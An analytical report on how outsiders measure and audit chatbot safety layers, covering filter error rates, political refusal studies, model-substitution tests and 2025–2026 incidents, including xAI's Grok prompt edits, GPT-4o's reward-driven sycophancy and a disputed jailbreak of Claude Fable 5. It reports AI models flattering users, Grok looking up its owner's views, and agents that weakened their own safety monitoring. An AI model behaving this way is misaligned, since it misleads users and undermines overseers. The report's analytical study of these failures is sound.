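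These services return a score, so the researchers could also tell whether errors came from a poor classifier or a badly placed threshold. On a third collection, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts. Someone who sees only whether a finished chatbot blocks a message can't make this distinction, because they don't have the scores.

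The error rates of OpenAI's service do not directly apply to ChatGPT, although Hartmann and colleagues describe the service as the chatbot's hate-speech filter. OpenAI can choose a different threshold for ChatGPT, and the model may refuse on its own. The figures date from 2024, and most of the vendors did not disclose which version of their model was running.

### Refusing and leaving things out

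Moderation can also remove part of an answer without notice. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured both refusals and omissions in 156,486 responses from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations.

About 3.3% of the responses were refusals. The researchers took error messages and refusals repeated word for word as signs of a filter, and refusals in varying words as signs of training. DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave stock replies and refused most often when asked in Russian.

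The form of a refusal is a useful but unreliable clue to which safety layer produced it. Training alone can make refusals very uniform, as it did with Llama 2's opening phrases. A filter can produce varied refusals if the provider has it pass blocked requests to another model that writes a new refusal each time. A refusal that the system prompt demands may read exactly like one that the model learned in training.

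Gemini allowed a more direct test because developers can turn off most of its filters. It refused much more often with the default filters than without them. But Noels and colleagues used an experimental Gemini model for one condition and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the other, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

The researchers identified facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned about a person, such as an accusation of a particular crime, and counted an omission when a model answered without mentioning such a fact. Baidu's Chinese model Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but omitted a lot, so counting only refusals would have made it look unusually open.

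The 80% rule penalises short answers. It also treats the majority as the standard, and most of the models came from Western companies. For people born in China, the models agreed on an accusation or a credit relating to crimes in only 9 of 57 cases, too few for a confident conclusion. Omission is the hardest outcome to trace to a layer. The fact may be missing from the training data, or the model may have left it out because of its training, a system prompt or a preference for brevity.

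*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning that DeepSeek displays with its final answers. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model evidently had the information, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the omission. The comparison does not show whether training or an instruction caused the omission.

Models can also add warnings instead of refusing. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports that six models declined to discuss restricted books in 0.07% of 40,800 tests. The amount of hedging and warning language in their answers varied with the type of book and how the question was framed.

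### Political limits in Chinese and Western models

China requires providers of generative AI to block content that the government considers a threat to the state, and services that could shape public opinion need a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the other five refused more than 2.8% of the time.

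Pan and Xu give two reasons to doubt that learning from a censored internet fully explains the Chinese models' refusals. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which would not be expected from a general difference in data or quality. They still caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, and seven of the nine models date from 2023.

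Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoid some of the problems of comparing different companies' models by changing one detail of a request and asking the same model again. Of the ten models tested, the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse help with a political activity set in China than with the same activity set abroad or in a fictional place. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and this held even for peaceful pro-government rallies.

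General caution about politics would not easily explain this behavior. The pattern matches earlier findings that Chinese censorship of social media tolerated some criticism but suppressed calls to collective action. Liu and colleagues concede that their experiments cannot separate limits in the weights from limits in the software that serves the model. However, they also found the China gap in open-weight models, which suggests that at least part of it is in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence on DeepSeek's R1, whose political refusals carried over to smaller models trained on its answers.

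In one case, API errors made part of the division between layers visible. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how much less often 19 models complied with requests for content critical of China than with harmless political requests. For Kimi K3, the gap was 64 percentage points. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts with a filter error, which can explain at most 27.5 points of the gap. The remaining 36.5 points or more came from responses that did not trigger a visible block, so the filter was probably not the only layer involved.

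Political influence can also enter a model before any safety layer exists. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of how Chinese state media gets into the text used to train models. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, which could happen without anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI choosing it.

Political refusals also occur outside Chinese products. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study in which major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. However, small samples can misleadingly suggest a double standard. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), eight models appeared to censor Western topics more than comparable Chinese topics in an 8-item test, but the pattern disappeared when the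 test had 32 items.

### Checking whether the model is the one on the label

In all of these studies, the researchers assume they know which model produced the answers. But a company that serves a model could keep the name while swapping in a cheaper model, compressing the original to save computing power, or retraining it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical check for such changes in *Model Equality Testing* (2024).

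Since the same model can answer one prompt in different ways, the tester collects many answers from the API and many from a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether the two collections differ more than chance would explain. This is a two-sample test. One measure of the difference is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are independent answers from the API, and k measures how similar two texts are. If both sources behave identically, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is zero.

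Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and a refusal, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy refuses 10% of the time and the API refuses 25% of the time. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, two from the API match with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and one from each match with probability 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.70. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.045.

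Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance could produce. She can mix the two collections, split them at random into two new ones, and recalculate the value, repeating this several thousand times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled collections, she concludes at the 5% level that the sources differ.

The test that Gao and colleagues recommend typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time when it had about ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression, a software bug or an added system prompt could each cause such a difference, so it does not prove deception.

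Later work has concentrated on providers that try to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues' *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, from 2025, found that text-only tests work poorly when a provider uses a different model for a random share of requests. If 5% of requests go to another model, every difference in the answers shrinks to a twentieth of its size, so a tester needs roughly 400 times (20²) as many samples to detect it.

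The *Rank-Based Uniformity Test* of Zhu and colleagues, also from 2025, avoids sending the API the same prompt repeatedly, since that may reveal the test. For each prompt, it scores one API answer alongside many answers from a trusted copy of the model and records where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks across many different prompts indicates a substitution.

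All three approaches work best for open-weight models, because the tester can run a trusted copy. For a closed model, an outsider can save answers and test whether later ones differ, but has no trusted copy to check whether the service was running the named model in the first place.

### Requests that go to another model

Some providers openly send certain requests to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing messages in emotionally sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked another one. It switched models message by message and said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, though many users would not have known to ask.

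A two-sample test can miss routing that depends on the topic. If a tester's prompts are all about geography and arithmetic, none of them triggers the switch, and the API passes however large the sample is. The tester would have to include sensitive prompts and compare the answers with those of a model that may refuse the same prompts even without routing.

Claude Fable 5's filters send some requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happens in under 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis recorded it in about 8% of the tasks it ran. These figures don't conflict, because one counts sessions and the other counts tasks, and the mix of work differed. A session can contain many requests, and it counts if even one of them is switched. If every session had ten requests with equal and independent chances of a switch, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests.

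Artificial Analysis ran benchmark tasks, which are harder and more technical than most chatbot requests and so probably touch the filtered subjects more often. Some also take many steps, any of which might trigger a switch. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary users, but it is relevant to interpreting Fable 5's benchmark scores, since Opus 4.8 contributed to some of them.

Rates for individual users can differ widely from both averages. If biology made up 2% of sessions and the filters rerouted all of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%. At launch, the filters blocked almost every biology question, so a biologist would have been using Opus 4.8 for most of her work.

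## Cases in which a layer was changed or its failure was disputed

Outsiders can seldom tell from their measurements which layer of a chatbot changed or who changed it. This sometimes emerges when a provider has to explain a public failure, or when a company and a government publicly fight over a model. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 concern a system prompt, a reward signal, a moderation filter and a provider's general power to alter its own model.

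### An edited system prompt at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users of the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began adding remarks about the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player and a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with first documenting the pattern. Gizmodo and CNBC then confirmed it.

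The remarks stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It eventually gave a vague explanation: at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the X bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this person had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks on employees' edits, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

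xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Nor did it explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access to the prompt or why the change at first went unnoticed, as Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell an employee acting alone from one doing what a superior wanted. Access records might have settled that, but xAI's promise covered only the prompts.

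This was the company's second such explanation in three months. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said Musk had no part in it. Babuschkin also argued that the system was working, because users could read the prompt and xAI reversed the change once they objected.

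Babuschkin was right that an open prompt had exposed the edit. But removing the line did not restore the old answers. The Decoder describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Retraining, a filter or different search results could explain this. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for transparency about these other controls.

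### Whether the published prompts are the ones running

xAI does publish more than several of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the X bot and the feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI inserts ahead of requests to its API. For Google DeepMind's and Meta's leading systems, the institute found no transparency about system prompts at all. A published prompt is useful for auditing only if it matches the one in use, however, and less than two months after the May incident it did not.

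Late on July 7, 2025, xAI updated some code that its Grok bot on X relied on. The bot then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. According to xAI, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to three passages. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to write extremist replies in extremist threads.

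The developer Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the sentence about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. If xAI identified the cause correctly, Grok was running on instructions that xAI had not published. The omission may not have been deliberate, since the old text came in through other code and xAI updated the repository by hand. Willison recommended that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when it goes into use, which would prevent oversights but wouldn't stop a company that wanted to hide something.

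Outsiders have few ways to check whether a chatbot's published prompt matches the one it uses. The simplest is to ask the chatbot for its prompt, but a model can make up an answer, and one with web access can find the published text and repeat it. Willison raises the possibility that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version at the time, found the regular Grok 4 prompt by searching and gave it as its own. If so, a match between its answer and the repository would not confirm which prompt it used.

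A more careful tester could send questions to a Grok model through the API, preceded by the published prompt, and compare the answers with the bot's replies on X. A difference might come from a hidden instruction, another model version, or posts the bot had read. If there were no difference, the tester could rule out something like the May edit, which affected answers on all kinds of subjects, but would learn little about an edit like February's, which only mattered for questions about misinformation. The published files are also incomplete, because xAI writes them as templates in a language called Jinja, and a program fills in the blanks when it assembles the text. Readers can't see what went into the blanks for a particular user.

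Some model behaviour does not correspond to any line in a prompt. In July 2025, xAI admitted that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to the statement quoted by Willison (2025), when a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The behaviour came from training combined with a search tool. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and published the change in its prompt repository, but reading the earlier prompt would not have revealed the problem.

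That November, Grok started praising Musk extravagantly on X, rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the bot. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* gives slight evidence that manipulation wasn't the only cause. When its reporter asked the private chatbot to compare the two men, it rated James's physique higher, so something specific to the X version probably contributed. xAI had updated its published prompts three days before, but one reporter's comparison can't show whether the new prompt, the posts on X or something else made the difference.

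### A reward signal that favoured flattery

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model passed the normal approval process but behaved in ways that OpenAI's own rules discourage. The company began rolling it out in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts users' complaints. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

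In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that several reward signals score each answer during reinforcement learning. Some measure whether the answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

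An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer two points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, a model that exactly solves the RLHF objective flatters 18% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and nobody asked for flattery. OpenAI did not disclose the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal counted.

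OpenAI also tested the update in several ways. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the evaluation and A/B test results, launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

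Part of the problem was that the A/B test was not independent of the training. Its measures included thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings was likely to do well on it.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, argues that optimising for such ratings will keep producing flattery and will also go wrong in other areas where the typical outcome is good and the average outcome is bad, or the reverse. For instance, an answer that slightly pleases 95 users (a gain of one point each) and badly harms five (a loss of 40 points each) gets 95% approval but does more harm than good.

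The post-mortem is fairly credible on the decision to launch, since OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that it had overridden its testers' doubts. Its explanation of the cause is harder to assess, because only OpenAI could test it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal. OpenAI did not publish the results of the A/B test or the number of testers who had objected. Comparing the model's new answers with saved ones could have shown that it had changed, but not why. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes lacked detail. It promised to start testing for sycophancy before launches, to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates.

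### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

In OpenAI's case, everyone soon agreed that the model had a problem. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether it mattered that researchers at Amazon had got past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic had released the model on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* uses unnamed sources on both sides to describe what followed. On Thursday evening, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about the jailbreak. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. The officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and provided no details of the threat. A letter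 imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The Commerce Department's controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

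According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had got past the filters only in their safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless.

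The comparison is good evidence about the tasks in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that gets past the filter on easy tasks may also work on hard ones. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique with Fable 5 on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found many of them, the bypass would be serious whatever Amazon had used it for. If the filter still blocked the requests, Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor would be well supported. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its public account does not describe such a test.

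Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions, which an AI model needs to be able to answer, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She has relevant expertise, but Anthropic had shown her the report. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, CyberScoop also found it odd that the reported capabilities were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

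The government objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official also said that other models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, a small flaw in the filter on a very capable model is alarming even if it has not yet let anything dangerous through. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with officials.

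Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a block rate of 99%, and a 10% chance at 99.9%. Neither block rate covers new variants of the technique. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

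The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict includes the old ones, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. But Anthropic, whose product CAISI was testing, reported the verdict without the test results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

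The FAR.AI tests that July found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but they don't settle the dispute. They took place after Anthropic had added the classifier, and they looked for broad jailbreaks, whereas the dispute was about a narrow one. Christopher Padilla, who had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the process more than the technical judgement. CyberScoop quotes him on the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

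### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Governments and developers had no common scale for deciding whether a jailbreak like Amazon's called for a shutdown or a routine repair. Anthropic therefore published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

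| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and types of task does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
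| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

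Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been severe. The same jailbreak leading to the same discovery scores zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If assessors accepted Anthropic's tests of Amazon's findings, they would score the capability gain as zero and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The official who worried about how powerful Mythos was would presumably want to score what the technique might make possible, and could rate it several levels higher. The scale clarifies where the two sides disagree, but someone still has to choose the tasks and run the comparison, and in June the published comparison came from Anthropic.

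A technique scores lower on the discoverability axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that publishing a technique so that others can check the provider's assessment can raise its severity.

Anthropic developed its draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) says the Forum's system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. He compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rank software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) also looks for lessons about scoring jailbreaks in two decades of such systems.

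The analogy between jailbreaks and software flaws is limited because jailbreaks can be harder to reproduce. A software flaw usually stays the same until somebody patches it, and others can reproduce it on their own copy of the program, whereas a jailbreak may work only some of the time, and the provider can change the filter before anyone else can test the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies whose safeguards fail have a large part in deciding how to grade the failures.

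### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military has based a legal argument on the general worry that providers can change a model after a customer has come to depend on it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Negotiations failed, and in early 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to keep contractors from using it in defence work.

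The government relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in Washington and the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in California. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the § 3252 designation. Two weeks later, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case.

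At the May 19 hearing, government lawyer Sharon Swingle told the court that the main issue was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she argued Anthropic had become more hostile in negotiations and might well set new "red lines". A military that had built Claude into its operations, she said, could then find that the model no longer did what it needed.

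Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the government can stop buying a product it distrusts, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. Swingle said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Dunbar also argued that the government typically reserves the supply-risk label for companies from adversary countries. Anthropic argued that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration.

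On September 25, the Washington court ruled for the government two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

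Anthropic had largely won in California a month earlier. The court there held that the government had violated free speech by basing the designation on the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The two rulings are compatible, because a government might have a reasonable security concern about a company and also punish it unlawfully for speaking out. The Defense Department made a narrower version of this argument in early September, saying that the two designations are "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

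In this sentence, Katsas accepts that a provider's control over its model can be a security risk to a customer. He is describing what Anthropic might do, and doesn't say that it had ever altered Claude to thwart the military. How quickly a provider could alter a model depends on who runs it. If Anthropic operates the service, it can rewrite the prompt or tighten a filter within days. If the Pentagon holds a fixed copy of the weights on its own computers, Anthropic can change only later versions. Even then, the Pentagon would have to trust that its copy had no hidden condition, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs imply that inspecting the weights can't always rule one out.

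The same reasoning applies to any provider that updates its models. A customer as powerful as the Pentagon can also press a provider to loosen a safeguard, and the public would have just as much trouble detecting the change.

### Which cases become public

These episodes are a poor guide to how often safety layers change for bad reasons, because they were unusually likely to come to light. Grok's "white genocide" replies were public and obviously off-topic. Millions of people use ChatGPT and could recognise its flattery. Amazon could call the White House, and Anthropic could afford to sue. A change that made a chatbot slightly less willing to criticise its owner would probably go unnoticed.

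If providers made 10 conspicuous changes and 100 quiet ones in a year, and outsiders discovered 90% of the conspicuous changes and 2% of the quiet ones, the public would know of nine conspicuous cases and two quiet ones. People might then conclude that most such changes are conspicuous, even though more than 90% were quiet.

Selective reporting can also exaggerate the problem. News outlets rarely report when a review process stops a bad edit, so a collection of incidents can't show how many failures the safeguards prevented.

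Nearly everything known about the causes comes from the companies involved. Only xAI identified the unauthorised edit and the revived instructions, and only OpenAI linked the flattery to its reward signals. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its AI agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. Such accounts deserve more trust when they embarrass the company or when others can check them. Anthropic claims that weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities, and anyone with Amazon's report could check this by repeating the test on those models. Outsiders cannot check xAI's claim that an employee acted without permission unless the company opens its records.

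Outside testers who find a flaw still depend on the provider to fix it. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors write that the companies listen to reports of flaws but dispute how severe the flaws are, decide by themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

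## What companies disclose and what the law lets auditors see

Outsiders know why Grok and GPT-4o misbehaved in 2025 only because xAI and OpenAI chose to explain. Two recurring surveys measure how much AI companies disclose without pressure from a scandal. State and European laws have begun to require some disclosure, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

### Two indexes of company disclosures

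*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 pieces of information about their leading models, such as the size of the training data or the default system prompt, with one point for each item disclosed. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the drafts or disclose more, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

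The final average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies probably changed less than that drop suggests, because the researchers kept only nine items unchanged, made many others stricter, and added low scorers such as xAI. But companies did become less cooperative. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the project, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

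Companies disclose less about how well their safeguards work than about what those safeguards are. All 13 companies publish the uses they prohibit. Eight list the safeguards they trained into the model, and five of those link each safeguard to a risk. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish tests of how well the safeguards work, but none provides the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat those tests. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about how they reduce their models' risks.

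The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a checklist. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, weighting the headings as they saw fit. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

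Under one heading, the institute looked at whether each company hires independent experts to check its safety evaluations, including the accuracy of the results and the company's interpretation of them. It found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let outsiders run their own tests before a release. Those tests can reveal dangers the company missed, but they don't show whether the company's published results are right.

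Both indexes score mainly what companies write, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. In its evidence table, the institute credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of Grok's system prompts, although in July 2025 Grok was running on instructions missing from the published files. In its summary, the institute praises Meta for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that cover catastrophic risks, but its evidence table describes a programme that covers only privacy and security flaws. Mistral and Z.ai earned credit for signing a 2024 pledge to publish safety frameworks, but two years later neither had published one.

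The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its much stricter filters, so Anthropic's grade mostly reflects the older Opus 4.7.

### What providers publish about each layer

The table combines the institute's evidence with the 2025 transparency index and the company documents described in earlier sections. Where an entry is based only on the index, it names the model that the index scored, because the company may have disclosed more since.

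| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | A "constitution", rewritten in January 2026 | The Model Spec, about 28,000 words, with dated versions | None | None |
| System prompts | Prompts for Claude's website and apps, without the descriptions of tools | None | None | Prompts for several Grok products, as templates |
| Filter policies | Broad categories of blocked requests | Broad categories; fuller policies shown to UK government testers | A list of safeguards for Gemini 2.5 | Nothing for Grok 3 |
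| Filter error rates | Selected figures, such as the block rate for one jailbreak | Catch rates on OpenAI's own test sets | None for Gemini 2.5 | None for Grok 3 |
| Preference data | No outside access to Claude 4's training data | The rulebook that raters follow, but no access to o3's training data | No outside access for Gemini 2.5 | No outside access for Grok 3 |

The Model Spec and the constitution set out how a model should behave, so outsiders can use them to identify behaviour the company didn't intend. OpenAI's raters follow the Model Spec when they compare answers, so it is unusually informative about training. But it doesn't show how raters applied it or how much their choices counted relative to other reward signals, and the problem with GPT-4o was in that weighting.

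Missing error rates are the largest gap for anyone trying to judge a filter. A catch rate alone doesn't show how often the filter blocks harmless requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. If it also blocks 1% of harmless requests, then out of 100,000 requests it stops 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests are harmless. If it blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests, that share falls to about 51%, but the provider could truthfully advertise a 95% catch rate in both cases.

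### Barriers to outside testing

Outsiders can measure some of what companies don't publish, but doing so often breaks the companies' rules. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues noted that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the testing that exposes weak safeguards. A company could suspend a researcher's account, often with no formal appeal. These terms may deter honest testers more than attackers, because researchers who need the same account for other work lose more from a ban than an attacker who can open another one.

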